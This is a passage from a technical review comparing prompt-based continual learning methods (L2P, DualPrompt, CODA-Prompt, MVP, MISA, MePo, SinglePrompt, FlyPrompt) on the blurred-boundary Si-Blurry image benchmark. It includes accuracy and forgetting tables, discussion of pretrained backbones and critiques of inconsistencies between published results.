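| DualPrompt | 76.62 + 11.42 = 88.04 | 40.80 + 18.24 = 59.04 | 62.43 + 27.18 = 89.61 |
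| CODA-Prompt | 80.91 + 9.95 = 90.86 | 48.09 + 18.49 = 66.58 | 62.90 + 27.43 = 90.33 |

Forgetting on CIFAR-100 is down to 10 to 12 points. Moon and colleagues found 55.46 points for L2P and 40.35 for DualPrompt, but they used a stricter by-class measure.

The other two datasets have low final accuracy for different reasons. On CUB-200, the methods reach a best accuracy of about 90%, as on CIFAR-100, but then lose more than twice as much of it as they do on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-R, their best accuracy averages only 59% to 67%, so most of the errors come from material the model never learned well.

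Part of the loss on CUB-200 may come from competition with similar species that arrive later, rather than from damage to what the model has learned.

Yan and colleagues also report backward transfer on CIFAR-100, which compares a task's final accuracy with its accuracy immediately after training on that task:

BWT = (1/(T − 1)) Σ_i (R_{T,i} − R_{i,i}),

where the sum runs over all tasks except the last. A negative value means that accuracy has fallen. It was +0.10 points for L2P, −2.93 for DualPrompt and −0.83 for CODA-Prompt, so by this measure the three methods forget almost nothing.

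The two scores can differ this much because accuracy on blurry classes often improves after a task ends. Suppose the first task contains horses, a disjoint class, and a few trucks, a blurry class assigned to the second task. After the first task, the model gets 90% of horses and 50% of trucks right, an average of 70%. After the second, it gets 84% and 90%, an average of 87%. At the end it gets 70% of each. Backward transfer is then zero because the average is back at 70%, but the forgetting score is 17 points, the drop from 87% to 70%. Backward transfer on Si-Blurry can therefore be near zero even when accuracy on disjoint classes has fallen considerably.

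### What the prompts themselves add

Training only the output layer on the same frozen backbone, with the same mask, would show how much the prompts contribute, but none of the three papers reports this baseline. Yan and colleagues list linear probing at 23.07% on CIFAR-100, but that figure and its standard deviation are identical to the 2023 result, so they appear to be copied from the unmasked run.

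The nearest substitute is a version of FlyPrompt, Yan and colleagues' own method, that uses the mask but has no separate prompts for different tasks and no averaged copies of the output layer. It finished at 73.22% on CIFAR-100 and 37.33% on ImageNet-R. Yan and colleagues do not say whether it keeps one shared prompt.

| Method, with mask | CIFAR-100 | Lead over stripped-down version | ImageNet-R | Lead over stripped-down version |
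|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 79.11% | 5.9 | 42.03% | 4.7 |
| DualPrompt | 76.62% | 3.4 | 40.80% | 3.5 |
| CODA-Prompt | 80.91% | 7.7 | 48.09% | 10.8 |

These leads measure the benefit of prompts if the stripped-down version has none, but only the benefit of having several if it keeps one. Either way, the leads on CIFAR-100 are much smaller than the 15 to 23 points that the mask adds.

The frozen version of RanPAC trains neither prompts nor an output layer by gradient descent. On CUB-200, it finished at 71.65% in Yan and colleagues' runs, about 9 points above the best of the three prompt methods, so the frozen features must contain enough information to identify many birds that the prompt methods get wrong. On ImageNet-R, RanPAC reached 44.39%, above L2P and DualPrompt but below CODA-Prompt.

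There is also no upper reference point, because none of the three papers trains a prompt method on all the Si-Blurry data together. The original papers did so offline and reached 89% to 91% on CIFAR-100 and 77% to 79% on ImageNet-R. Masked CODA-Prompt scores about 8 to 10 points lower on CIFAR-100 and 29 to 31 points lower on ImageNet-R.

Those offline models trained on each image many times, so the shortfall reflects both forgetting and the limits of a single pass. Running the same methods once through a fully shuffled stream would separate the two. On ImageNet-R, such a run could well end far below 77%, because the methods' best accuracies are so low.

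### Dependence on the pretrained backbone

Yan and colleagues ran the three methods, with the mask, on six versions of ViT-Base. Two were pretrained on labelled images, one on ImageNet-21k alone and the other on ImageNet-21k followed by ImageNet-1k. The other four were pretrained without labels, using iBOT, DINO and MoCo v3. The table gives final accuracy for L2P, DualPrompt and CODA-Prompt, in that order.

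| Pretraining | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, 21k | 79.11 / 76.62 / 80.91 | 42.03 / 40.80 / 48.09 | 61.42 / 62.43 / 62.90 |
| Labels, 21k then 1k | 68.96 / 67.04 / 69.47 | 42.22 / 47.39 / 44.30 | 45.00 / 46.39 / 45.18 |
| iBOT, 21k | 67.61 / 67.14 / 63.38 | 36.95 / 35.91 / 39.44 | 24.51 / 21.84 / 20.82 |
| iBOT, 1k | 62.28 / 53.56 / 61.30 | 39.86 / 39.19 / 42.64 | 31.21 / 30.53 / 33.61 |
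| DINO, 1k | 59.13 / 55.71 / 58.91 | 36.58 / 35.40 / 38.23 | 32.47 / 29.49 / 31.85 |
| MoCo v3, 1k | 39.07 / 58.20 / 58.55 | 16.27 / 30.24 / 31.72 | 20.00 / 21.93 / 24.10 |

For L2P on CIFAR-100, changing the backbone makes a difference of 40 points, slightly more than the gap between the two papers. No method is best throughout. CODA-Prompt leads on CIFAR-100 with both backbones pretrained on labelled data, while L2P leads with iBOT and DINO. Many of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

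Labels seem to matter more than the number of images. Accuracy on CUB-200 is 61% to 63% with the backbone trained on ImageNet-21k with labels, but 21% to 25% with the larger iBOT backbone, which learned from the same collection. Training with labels pushes different categories apart, including many kinds of bird, which helps a frozen backbone separate 200 species. However, Yan and colleagues describe one learning rate for these runs, and it may suit the backbones trained with labels better.

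Further training the backbone on ImageNet-1k (second row) lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy by about 10 points for all three methods. If Moon and colleagues used a backbone of that kind, it could account for much of L2P's remaining gap between the papers. It would not explain DualPrompt's gap on ImageNet-R, where the second backbone did better.

A weaker backbone can also make forgetting look milder. Switching L2P from the labelled ImageNet-21k backbone to the larger iBOT one lowers its forgetting score on CUB-200 from 29.15 to 19.09 points, but also lowers its final accuracy from 61.42% to 24.51%.

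None of these six backbones had the benchmarks' categories removed from its pretraining data. To measure the effect of that overlap, Kang and colleagues tested a backbone pretrained without the 389 of 1,000 ImageNet classes that resembled classes in CIFAR or Tiny-ImageNet. The table shows final accuracy. DualPrompt has no mask here, while MISA, their own method, adds the mask and pretrained prompts.

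| Dataset | DualPrompt, usual / reduced pretraining | MISA, usual / reduced pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 56.82 / 42.7 | 80.98 / 53.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 48.72 / 31.2 | 74.84 / 47.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 29.24 / 26.7 | 43.92 / 35.9 |

DualPrompt loses 14 points on CIFAR-100 and 18 on Tiny-ImageNet, but fewer than 3 on ImageNet-R, which was not used to choose the classes to remove. This suggests that the usual scores owe a good deal to categories the backbone has already seen. MISA still beats DualPrompt, but it loses 27 points on each of the first two datasets, so its high accuracy depends heavily on what the backbone has seen.

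Removing classes also reduces the amount and variety of pretraining data, so overlap may not explain the whole drop. The network may also be smaller, like the one pretrained on 611 ImageNet classes in the *GACL* experiments. DualPrompt finished at 22.74% on CIFAR-100 in those experiments, compared with 42.7% in Kang and colleagues' test. If both used the same backbone, this is another 20-point gap between published results for DualPrompt, this time with neither paper using the batch mask.

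Kang and colleagues also tried two larger changes of domain. With a backbone trained on YFCC100M, a collection of online photographs, unmasked DualPrompt finished ImageNet-R at 30.3%, about the same as with the usual backbone. With the reduced backbone, it finished at 49.4% on microscope images of bowel tissue, which are unlike anything in ImageNet. That dataset has only nine tissue types, so choosing among them is much easier than choosing among 100 or 200 classes.

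Kang and colleagues did not run L2P or CODA-Prompt on the reduced backbone, and Yan and colleagues did not use that backbone. It is therefore unknown how well the three methods, with the mask, would learn categories that are new to the backbone.

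## What did methods designed for blurred streams add?

Moon and colleagues published the Si-Blurry benchmark together with the first prompt method for it, Mask and Visual Prompt tuning (MVP). MVP starts from DualPrompt and chooses one prompt for each image. It makes four changes, two to address forgetting and two to address the imbalance between major and minor classes.

### MVP's four parts

The first part is a learned mask. Each prompt has its own mask, with one number per class, and the model multiplies the logits by the mask of the chosen prompt. A small mask entry also reduces the gradient on that class's logit. In the earlier truck example, where "horse" has a logit of 2, an entry of 0.2 cuts the gradient from 0.665 to 0.057. Moon and colleagues reason that each prompt serves a region of similar-looking classes, so its mask can reduce the problem to an easier choice among those classes.

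Because this mask depends on the prompt rather than the batch, it can fail to protect classes missing from the batch. Horses and cows look alike and would probably share a prompt, so its mask has to keep both classes active. Training on a batch with cows but no horses can then still lower the horse score.

The second part is a contrastive loss for the prompt keys. Moon and colleagues found that L2P's keys converged to a single point, which made prompt selection meaningless. Their loss is

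L = −log(s_n / (s_p + s_n)),

where s_p adds up exp(d / (C + 1)) over all pairs of a key and an image's query, and s_n does the same over all pairs of keys. Here d is the cosine distance and C is the number of times the model has chosen the key. The loss falls when keys move apart or move closer to the images. The count C makes a well-used key harder to move. If the distance grows from 0.5 to 0.6, the term for an unused key rises from 1.65 to 1.82, but the term for a key chosen nine times rises only from 1.05 to 1.06.

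The third part gives more weight to images whose gradients the rest of the batch outweighs. For each image, MVP compares two gradients on the weights of the image's class, one from the image alone and one averaged over the batch. It then multiplies the image's loss by the square of the cosine distance between them. Suppose a batch contains one horse and 31 other images, and the model assigns a horse probability of 0.1 to the horse and 0.05 to each of the others. The horse raises the horse logit in proportion to 0.9, and the others together lower it in proportion to 1.55. If all 32 feature vectors point in roughly the same direction, the two gradients are opposed, the distance is 2, and the horse's loss is multiplied by four. For a class that fills half the batch, the distance would be close to zero. MVP averages this weighted loss with the ordinary one, so no image drops out.

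The fourth part of MVP scales an image's features by how much the model can still learn from it. It divides the feature vector by d + m, where d is the vector's cosine distance from the output weights of the correct class and m is a fixed margin. A large distance shrinks the features, which brings the class probabilities closer together. Moon and colleagues intend this to raise the loss, but it does so reliably only when the model already classifies the image correctly. For example, if a truck picture has logits of 2 for truck, 1 for horse and 0 for tractor, halving its features raises the loss from 0.41 to 0.68. If the truck and horse logits are swapped, so that the model mistakes the truck for a horse, halving the features lowers the loss from 1.41 to 1.18.

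### How much MVP gains

Moon and colleagues tested the parts on CIFAR-100 without stored images. The table gives averages and standard deviations over five runs.

| Parts added to DualPrompt | Anytime accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.07% ± 4.16 | 56.82% ± 3.49 |
| Learned mask | 67.64% ± 3.81 | 58.52% ± 3.28 |
| Contrastive loss | 66.37% ± 4.59 | 58.63% ± 1.18 |
| Gradient-based weighting | 67.45% ± 5.21 | 56.11% ± 3.20 |
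| Feature scaling | 67.45% ± 3.78 | 57.93% ± 2.11 |
| Mask and contrastive loss | 68.08% ± 6.46 | 60.20% ± 3.28 |
| Weighting and scaling | 67.66% ± 3.47 | 58.28% ± 2.95 |
| All four | 68.10% ± 4.91 | 62.59% ± 2.38 |

Together, the four parts raise final accuracy by 5.8 points. Given the variation between runs, the difference between two five-run averages is uncertain by about 2 points, so the total gain is probably real. The changes from single parts, between −0.7 and +1.8 points, could be due to chance, as could the 1-point gain in anytime accuracy.

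In the same test with 2,000 stored images, each of the four parts alone yields between 2.6 and 3.6 points of the full method's 3.7-point gain. This is a reason to doubt that the parts solve four separate problems. Something that all the MVP runs share, such as a learning rate different from the baseline's, may be responsible for the gains.

Later comparisons were less favourable to MVP. When both methods used the batch mask, MVP finished about 16 points below L2P in Yan and colleagues' CIFAR-100 runs. Michel, Wang and colleagues (2025) also masked both methods in *Online Prototypes and Class-Wise Hypergradients for Online Continual Learning with Pre-Trained Models*, and found MVP 3 to 15 points behind L2P on CIFAR-100, depending on the learning rate. Lower accuracy can come from poor learning as well as forgetting, but Kang and colleagues also measured accuracy on the first task after each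 later task and found that MVP failed to retain it.

Kang and colleagues found other cases where MVP did worse than DualPrompt, the method it builds on. With the backbone pretrained without classes similar to CIFAR's, MVP's final accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 35.5%, compared with 42.7% for DualPrompt. When ImageNet-R arrived in 200 tasks of one new class each, MVP's final accuracy was 5.2% and DualPrompt's was 31.2%. MVP also took about twice as long per batch, 2.75 seconds compared with 1.31.

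Replacing the learned mask may not be enough to fix MVP. Adding both the batch mask and pretrained prompts raised its final accuracy on ImageNet-R from 31.96% to only 33.52%, so some other part of MVP seems to limit its accuracy.

### MISA: prompts trained before the stream

MISA (Mask and Initial Session Adaption), by Kang and colleagues, keeps DualPrompt's design but uses the batch mask and gives the prompts a better start. Randomly initialised prompts have only one pass over the stream in which to become useful. MISA therefore warms them up beforehand:

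1. Attach the prompts and a temporary output layer to the frozen backbone.
2. Train both on ImageNet-1k for three passes, with the ordinary classification loss.
3. Discard the output layer and keep the prompts as starting values for the stream.

Kang and colleagues also want prompts that later training will not easily degrade. They build on sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a method for finding parameters whose loss stays low when they change slightly. At each step, SAM moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then lowers the loss measured at that point. This guards against the worst small change, but training on new classes may push the parameters in another direction.

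Forgetting-aware minimization uses the direction in which new classes would push them. Kang and colleagues split ImageNet-1k into 900 classes for the main task and 100 held-out classes, from which they draw ten at a time. If θ stands for the trained parameters, the objective is

minimize L(θ + δ; main classes), with δ = −ρ g / ‖g‖,

where g is the gradient of the loss on the held-out classes and ρ is the length of the step. Because of the minus sign, δ is a step that improves performance on the held-out classes. The method therefore simulates a little training on new material and then asks for a low loss on the old.

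Suppose the simulated step raises the loss from 0.10 to 0.60 for one set of prompts and from 0.15 to 0.25 for another. The first set is better under the ordinary training objective, but the second is better under forgetting-aware minimization.

Prompts have so few parameters that SAM had trouble finding a flat region of the loss. During the warm-up, Kang and colleagues therefore pass each prompt through a small two-layer network and add the output to the prompt. They store the resulting prompts and discard the network before the stream begins.

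The next table shows anytime accuracy as they add each step to DualPrompt with the batch mask.

| Warm-up | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.84% | 45.59% |
| Ordinary training | 77.21% | 47.71% |
| SAM and the small network | 79.13% | 49.99% |
| Forgetting-aware minimization and the small network | 80.55% | 50.89% |

The complete warm-up adds 5.7 points on CIFAR-100, less than the 7.8 points that the mask adds to unmasked DualPrompt. The last step of the warm-up contributes 1.4 of the 5.7 points, which is about as large as the uncertainty in the difference, although the step also helps on ImageNet-R.

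The third row combines SAM with a small extra network. In a separate test on ImageNet-R, SAM alone improved on ordinary warm-up by less than 0.1 points, and adding the network gained another 2.3. The network may therefore account for most of the improvement, but Kang and colleagues do not report results for it without SAM.

MISA reaches a final accuracy of 80.98% on CIFAR-100. With the mask in place, the warm-up lowers the forgetting score only from 11.71 to 10.35 points, so it mainly helps the model learn. A better prompt design can help as much as the warm-up. In Yan and colleagues' runs, masked CODA-Prompt reached 80.91% without a warm-up, compared with 80.75% for MISA.

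### Does MISA need the pretraining data?

An obvious objection is that many pretrained models come without their training images. Kang and colleagues respond with three tests on ImageNet-R.

| Warm-up data | Backbone pretrained on | Anytime accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-1k | 50.89% | 43.92% |
| 100 ImageNet classes | ImageNet-1k | 49.5% | 43.0% |
| CUB-200 | ImageNet-1k | 43.4% | 36.6% |
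| ImageNet-1k | YFCC100M | 49.3% | 42.3% |

Warming up on a tenth of the ImageNet classes works nearly as well as using all of them, and the warm-up data need not be the data that trained the backbone. The variety of the data seems to matter more, since warming up on images of birds gave lower anytime accuracy than the 45.59% that Kang and colleagues got with the mask and no warm-up.

These tests share a weakness. The classes in ImageNet-R are ImageNet classes, so prompts warmed up on ImageNet-1k have already been trained on photographs of the same categories, even when the backbone has not. The YFCC100M test also has no run with the mask alone, so it is unclear how much of its result comes from the warm-up. The test with a backbone trained without similar classes is stronger evidence for CIFAR-100, because Kang and colleagues left those classes out of the warm-up too. Even there, the mask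 accounts for an unknown share of MISA's 11-point lead over unmasked DualPrompt.

### Learning rates on a one-pass stream

The methods described so far all depend on a learning rate chosen in advance. Michel and colleagues point out that researchers can't tune this rate fairly on a one-pass stream, because the data are gone after the first attempt. Researchers usually give every method the same rate or reuse one from another dataset, but the best rate differs between methods and between datasets. The rate also affects forgetting. With a rate of 0.05, DualPrompt did well on the last of ten CIFAR-100 tasks and badly on the early ones, while a rate of 0.00005 preserved the early tasks better.

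Methods designed for blurred streams add two components to existing prompt methods. The first keeps a running mean of each class's features as a prototype. At every update, the output layer is also trained to classify all the prototypes collected so far. This trains it to distinguish horses from trucks even when no batch contains both, which a batch mask alone does not do.

The prototypes stay usable because the backbone is frozen. When Michel and colleagues unfroze it and trained L2P on disjoint tasks at a learning rate of 0.0005, accuracy fell below 10% with or without prototypes.

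The second component adjusts the learning rate separately for each class. It multiplies the gradient on a class's output weights by a coefficient a_c, which starts at 1 and changes by

a_c ← a_c + γ (g_t · g_{t−1}),

where g_t and g_{t−1} are the current and previous gradients for that class. If they point in similar directions, the last step was probably too short, and the coefficient rises. If they point in opposite directions, the step overshot, and the coefficient falls. For gradients of (0.3, 0.1) and then (0.2, 0.1), the product is 0.07. If the second were (−0.2, −0.1), it would be −0.07. This is a hypergradient method, meaning that it applies gradient descent to the learning rate itself.

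All results in the table are for Si-Blurry on CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, batches of ten images and the batch mask. The scores are averages of the accuracies after each task, not the anytime accuracy used elsewhere. Each cell lists results at learning rates of 0.00005, 0.0005 and 0.005.

| Method | Alone | With prototypes | With prototypes and hypergradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 47.37 / 71.45 / 67.35 | 69.68 / 82.05 / 79.25 | 73.01 / 82.39 / 78.17 |
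| DualPrompt | 46.07 / 72.03 / 65.72 | 66.35 / 82.15 / 72.30 | 72.41 / 82.06 / 71.91 |
| CODA-Prompt | 54.38 / 77.23 / 64.04 | 75.02 / 84.00 / 73.12 | 77.71 / 84.39 / 74.61 |
| MVP | 44.32 / 60.96 / 52.29 | 77.16 / 82.52 / 62.56 | 78.49 / 82.46 / 64.12 |

All four methods do best at a learning rate of 0.0005, a tenth of the rate that Kang's and Yan's groups used. On ImageNet-R, CODA-Prompt scored 56.38% at 0.0005 and 28.47% at 0.005. Published results at 0.005 may therefore understate how well some methods perform, although Michel and colleagues used small batches, which mean more updates per image and favour a lower rate.

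Most of the improvement comes from the prototypes. At the middle rate, they add 7 to 22 points and bring the four methods within 2 points of one another. Much of the difference between these methods on CIFAR-100 therefore came from how well they trained the output layer rather than from their prompts. A larger gap remained on ImageNet-R, where results ranged from 56.94% for MVP to 64.55% for CODA-Prompt.

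Hypergradients help mainly when the learning rate is too low. On CIFAR-100, they add 1.3 to 6.1 points at the lowest rate and change the scores by less than half a point at the middle one. The choice of rate still matters, since CODA-Prompt's scores on CUB-200 differ by up to 28 points across the three rates even with both additions. The method also adds a new setting, γ, but raising it from 0.001 to 1 changed the results by less than 2 points.

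### Changing the backbone with Online-LoRA

Some methods for blurred streams change the transformer's own weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps a pretrained weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to W. For a 768 × 768 matrix and a rank of 4, this means training 6,144 parameters instead of 589,824.

Online-LoRA applies the idea to streams without task numbers. According to *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025), it monitors the training loss in real time and regularises the weights to preserve what the model has learned. A rise in the loss can signal a task boundary because the loss tends to rise when unfamiliar classes arrive. In Si-Blurry, a large group of new disjoint classes should raise the loss visibly, but a few scattered images of a minor class would barely change it. Kang's and Michel's groups did not include Online-LoRA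 in their Si-Blurry comparisons, so those results do not show how it ranks against masked prompt methods.

### Rehearsing for the stream with MePo

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MePo*, prepare the whole backbone for continual learning before the stream begins. Where MISA simulates a single step of training on new classes, MePo (Meta Post-Refinement) simulates whole streams. Each round has four steps:

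1. Draw 100 ImageNet-1k classes and divide them into a sequence of artificial tasks.
2. Train the backbone and a temporary output layer on these tasks in order.
3. Train the backbone on held-out images of all 100 classes together, to correct the bias from step 2.
4. Move the backbone from its weights θ at the start of the round towards the resulting weights θ̂, by θ ← θ + η(θ̂ − θ).

Over many rounds, this favours starting weights that still work well after sequential training. The standard backbone takes 50 rounds of about 14 minutes each on one graphics card, or roughly 12 hours in total, and any later method can reuse the resulting weights.

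MePo's second part corrects the features during the stream. When two or three classes dominate a batch, the variation in its features is unrepresentative. MePo therefore stores a reference covariance matrix, computed from the mean features of 1,000 ImageNet classes, and transforms each batch's features to match it. If a feature has a variance of 4 in the batch and 1 in the reference, and is uncorrelated with the others, the transformation halves the feature's value. The model then classifies a blend of the original and transformed features, with weight α on the transformed ones.

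Sun and colleagues give the transformation as A = L_cur⁻¹L_pre, where L_cur and L_pre are the Cholesky factors of the batch and reference covariances. This formula does not generally produce this match. Because the paper writes features as rows, the match requires A = L_cur⁻ᵀL_preᵀ. A batch of 64 images also cannot determine the covariance of 768 features, so they add a small constant to the diagonal to make the matrix invertible.

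The follow-up *MePo++* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaces the ImageNet labels with clusters of similar images. It also adds a loss that keeps features of the same class together across the original and transformed versions. The table gives the paper's final accuracy on Si-Blurry for each method alone, with MePo and with MePo++.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
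| L2P | 77.73 / 83.98 / 84.88 | 38.16 / 45.89 / 48.10 | 56.31 / 63.30 / 66.34 |
| DualPrompt | 58.09 / 66.48 / 72.00 | 30.71 / 36.76 / 40.77 | 47.08 / 52.16 / 53.87 |
| MISA | 80.75 / 83.99 / 84.01 | 45.08 / 49.18 / 50.20 | 60.20 / 64.75 / 68.63 |

Every combination improves, and the gains are larger than those from most other additions to a masked method. The best CIFAR-100 result is still below the 87.53% that Park and colleagues report for SinglePrompt.

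Which part of MePo helps depends on the backbone. With the standard backbone, pretrained on labelled images, refining the weights raised MISA's final accuracy by 0.7 points on ImageNet-R and lowered it by 0.6 on CUB-200, while the covariance correction alone added 2.8 and 5.1. With the iBOT backbone, pretrained without labels, refinement alone raised MISA's accuracy on CUB-200 from 23.66% to 40.38%. Some of that gain may come from training the backbone on labels for the first time. The follow-up, *MePo++*, includes a control for extra training, but only on the standard backbone. Ordinary joint training before the stream added 1.8 points to DualPrompt's final accuracy on CIFAR-100, and the follow-up's rehearsal added 7.2.

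Overlap with ImageNet-R's categories is less of a concern here than for MISA's warm-up. Refining MISA's backbone on CIFAR-100 rather than ImageNet barely changed its final accuracy, from 49.18% to 49.33% on ImageNet-R and from 64.75% to 65.11% on CUB-200.

Michel and colleagues' objection about tuning applies to the choice of α. The main results in *MePo* use whichever of six values gave the highest anytime accuracy for each method, dataset and backbone, and nobody could make that choice during a single pass. For MISA on the standard backbone, fixing α at 0.3 would lower anytime accuracy by at most 1.2 points. The drop would be 8.4 points on CUB-200 with a backbone further trained on ImageNet-1k. The follow-up uses 0.3 by default.

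Some results also differ between the two papers. *MePo* reports a final accuracy of 55.13% on ImageNet-R for L2P with the refined backbone, but the follow-up lists 45.89%, which reduces the gain from 17 points to 8. With the backbone further trained on ImageNet-1k, *MePo* reports that its method lowers DualPrompt's final accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 67.22% to 57.95%. The follow-up repeats the 57.95% but lists the baseline as 54.00%, which turns the 9-point loss into a 4-point gain.

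The higher baseline is close to the 67.04% that Yan and colleagues got for DualPrompt with the batch mask on the same kind of backbone, so the two baselines may differ in whether they used the mask. The pattern is similar for the standard backbone, where DualPrompt reaches 72.00% on CIFAR-100 with MePo++, less than the 76.62% that Yan and colleagues got with the original backbone and the mask.

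## Does it matter which prompt is chosen?

L2P, DualPrompt, MVP and MISA all choose an image's prompt by comparing its features with learned keys. Two papers from 2026 find that this works badly. Park and colleagues use the same prompt for every image instead, while Yan and colleagues keep several sets of prompts and replace the keys with a better selection rule. On Si-Blurry CIFAR-100 without stored images, the first approach finishes at 87.53% and the second at 86.76%, so these scores do not show whether the choice of prompt matters.

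### What the keys choose

Park and colleagues trained L2P, MVP and MISA on CIFAR-100 with ten prompts each, then counted how often each model selected each prompt for each class. If the keys responded to image content, most images of horses would get the same prompt or the same few. L2P and MVP showed no visible link between class and prompt. MISA separated the classes slightly better but rarely or never used some of its prompts. Park and colleagues warn that when prompts are selected this way, what the model learns about a class ends up scattered over several prompts, and training on later classes can overwrite a prompt still used for an earlier class.

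DualPrompt allows a stricter check because each of its expert prompts belongs to one task. On average, it picked the right task's prompt for less than half of the test images. Guessing among ten tasks would be right 10% of the time, so the keys carry some information about the task.

The paper also examines ConvPrompt, which blends prompts, weighting each by the cosine similarity between its key and the image. An image's similarity to its own task's keys was close to zero for every task. This is weaker evidence of failure, because the blend depends on how the keys' similarities compare with one another, and larger entries in a prompt can offset a small weight.

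Prompts could also be useful without corresponding to class labels, for example if one suited drawings and another suited photographs. Accuracy is therefore a better test of their usefulness than selection counts.

### Choosing by key, at random or not at all

For that test, Park and colleagues ran MISA without its warm-up on Si-Blurry CIFAR-100 and changed only how it chooses prompts. The first two layers have one shared prompt each, and the next three have a pool of ten.

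| Variant | Trainable parameters | Anytime accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten prompts, chosen by key | 560,000 | 79.89% | 82.12% |
| Ten prompts, chosen at random | 553,000 | 79.78% | 81.85% |
| One prompt | 138,000 | 81.05% | 82.38% |

The final accuracies are within about half a point of one another. Each has a standard deviation of 1.7 to 2.0 points over five runs, so the experiment could have missed a benefit of about a point, but not a large one.

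The random variant presumably drew prompts at random during training as well as testing. Each prompt would then have trained on a random tenth of the images, and all ten would have learned much the same thing. The result therefore shows that learned selection did no better than unspecialised prompts, but not what happens when an image gets the wrong specialised prompt. Training with the keys and drawing prompts at random only at test time would measure that.

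### SinglePrompt

Park and colleagues built their method, SinglePrompt, on this result. It has three parts:

1. Each of the first five layers has one prompt, inserted by prefix tuning, with 20 vectors for the keys and 20 for the values.
2. The output layer scores classes by cosine similarity.
3. The batch mask leaves absent classes out of the loss.

The prompts have 5 × 40 × 768 = 153,600 parameters and the output layer for 100 classes has 76,800, for a total of about 230,000, which is 60% fewer than MISA has. Dropping prompt selection also saves time, because the method no longer needs a first pass through the backbone to get a query. A CIFAR-100 run took 1,590 seconds, compared with 3,405 for MISA.

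The logit of class c is

z_c = (1/τ) (g · w_c) / (‖g‖ ‖w_c‖),

where g is the feature vector, w_c the learned weight vector of the class and τ a temperature of 0.1. (The paper calls w_c a prototype, but it is a trained output weight, not a mean feature.) In the earlier example of two classes with cosines of 0.8 and 0.6, the older class lost because its weights were shorter. Here the logits are 8 and 6, so it wins.

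The temperature is needed because a cosine cannot exceed 1. In a batch with 19 classes and no temperature, even a perfect match could get a probability of at most 29%, and training would keep adjusting the model for images it already classifies well. Dividing by 0.1 widens the range of the logits from [−1, 1] to [−10, 10], so the probability can come close to 1.

SinglePrompt's final accuracy is 87.53% on CIFAR-100, 82.87% on Tiny-ImageNet and 58.88% on ImageNet-R, compared with 80.98%, 74.84% and 43.92% for MISA. On CIFAR-100, its lead over MISA is about 6 to 7 points whether none, half or all of the classes are disjoint.

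Most of that lead comes from changes other than abandoning prompt selection. With an ordinary linear output layer, SinglePrompt scores 82.37%, only 1.4 points above MISA. Without the batch mask, it drops to 51.81%, and its forgetting score rises from 5.89 to 48.19 points. One prompt is therefore enough only if something else protects the output layer.

The comparison with MISA is also imperfect because Park and colleagues copied all their baseline results from Kang and colleagues. When Park and colleagues ran MISA's design themselves without the warm-up, it reached 82.12%, higher than the copied score for the complete method. Some difference between the two groups' set-ups must have raised the newer scores.

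The way the prompt enters the transformer matters more than the choice among ten prompts did. With everything else in place, prompt tuning finished at 84.37%, a small trainable network beside each layer's own at 84.34%, and a single shared LoRA module at 81.25%. The number of layers matters less. Using three to six gave 87.0% to 87.5%, while nine and twelve gave about 86%. (The parameter counts listed for nine and twelve layers match seven and eight, so the paper may have mislabelled those runs.)

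### What counts as the right prompt

Yan and colleagues also found that DualPrompt, MVP and MISA often choose an unsuitable set of prompts on Si-Blurry. This weakness is the starting point for their method, FlyPrompt, which trains one set of prompts, called an expert, for each task.

Their measure is more lenient than Park and colleagues' because it counts a choice as correct if the chosen set was trained on any image of the true class. On CIFAR-100, nearly every set was trained on a few images of each blurry class, so almost any choice is correct for those classes, which make up half the total. For the other half, the disjoint classes, a random choice among the five sets is correct a fifth of the time. Guessing would therefore score about 60% overall, and the two papers' selection accuracies cannot be compared.

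In a second test, an oracle with access to the true label always supplied a correct set. The earlier methods still fell short, so Yan and colleagues conclude that poor selection is only half of the problem and that the other half is how well each set works with the output layer. The lenient definition of a correct set weakens this test too, because the oracle may assign a truck picture to a set trained on only ten trucks. An oracle that always picked the set from the class's home task might have left a smaller gap.

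The paper also compares the features that different prompt sets produce for the same images, after subtracting the features they have in common. The remaining features differed between MVP's prompts, which the paper presents as evidence of specialisation. But the subtraction hides how large these differences are, and prompts can alter features differently while still leading to nearly the same predictions.

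### Choosing by regression

FlyPrompt's router uses the same calculation as RanPAC, with prompt sets in place of classes. It adds each training image's randomly expanded features, φ, to a running sum for the prompt set now in training. These sums form the columns of a matrix Q. With G as the Gram matrix, the model then solves

U = (G + λI)⁻¹Q

and sends a test image to the set with the highest entry in φU. (The pseudocode attaches the current prompt when it collects the features, while the equations use the backbone alone.)

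A simplified case shows how the router handles a blurry class. Suppose all truck pictures have the same φ, which has length 1 and is at right angles to the φ of every other class. Of 500 trucks, 460 arrive while the second set is training and 10 arrive during each of the other four. With λ = 10, a truck picture scores 460/510 = 0.90 for the second set and 10/510 = 0.02 for each of the others. The router therefore sends trucks to the set that trained on the most of them.

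Yan and colleagues prove that the router's expected squared error exceeds that of the best router of its kind by at most the order of

√(log N / M) + 1/(λ√N) + λ,

where N is the number of images and M the number of random features. More features reduce the first term and more images the second, while λ has to balance the second against the third. To get from small squared error to correct choices, they also assume that the right set always leads by a fixed margin. That assumption is doubtful on a blurred stream, where very similar trucks can arrive during any task.

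The choice of router affects FlyPrompt's accuracy. On CIFAR-100, final accuracy was 83.80% when the router chose by similarity to each set's mean feature, 82.76% with a small trained network and 86.76% with regression. On the bird photographs of CUB-200, the figures were 66.66%, 67.92% and 73.40%, respectively.

### Averaged output layers

FlyPrompt's other part addresses the mismatch between early, frozen prompt sets and a shared output layer that keeps changing. Each set keeps two slowly changing copies of the output layer. After every update, a copy changes by

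W_copy ← αW_copy + (1 − α)W,

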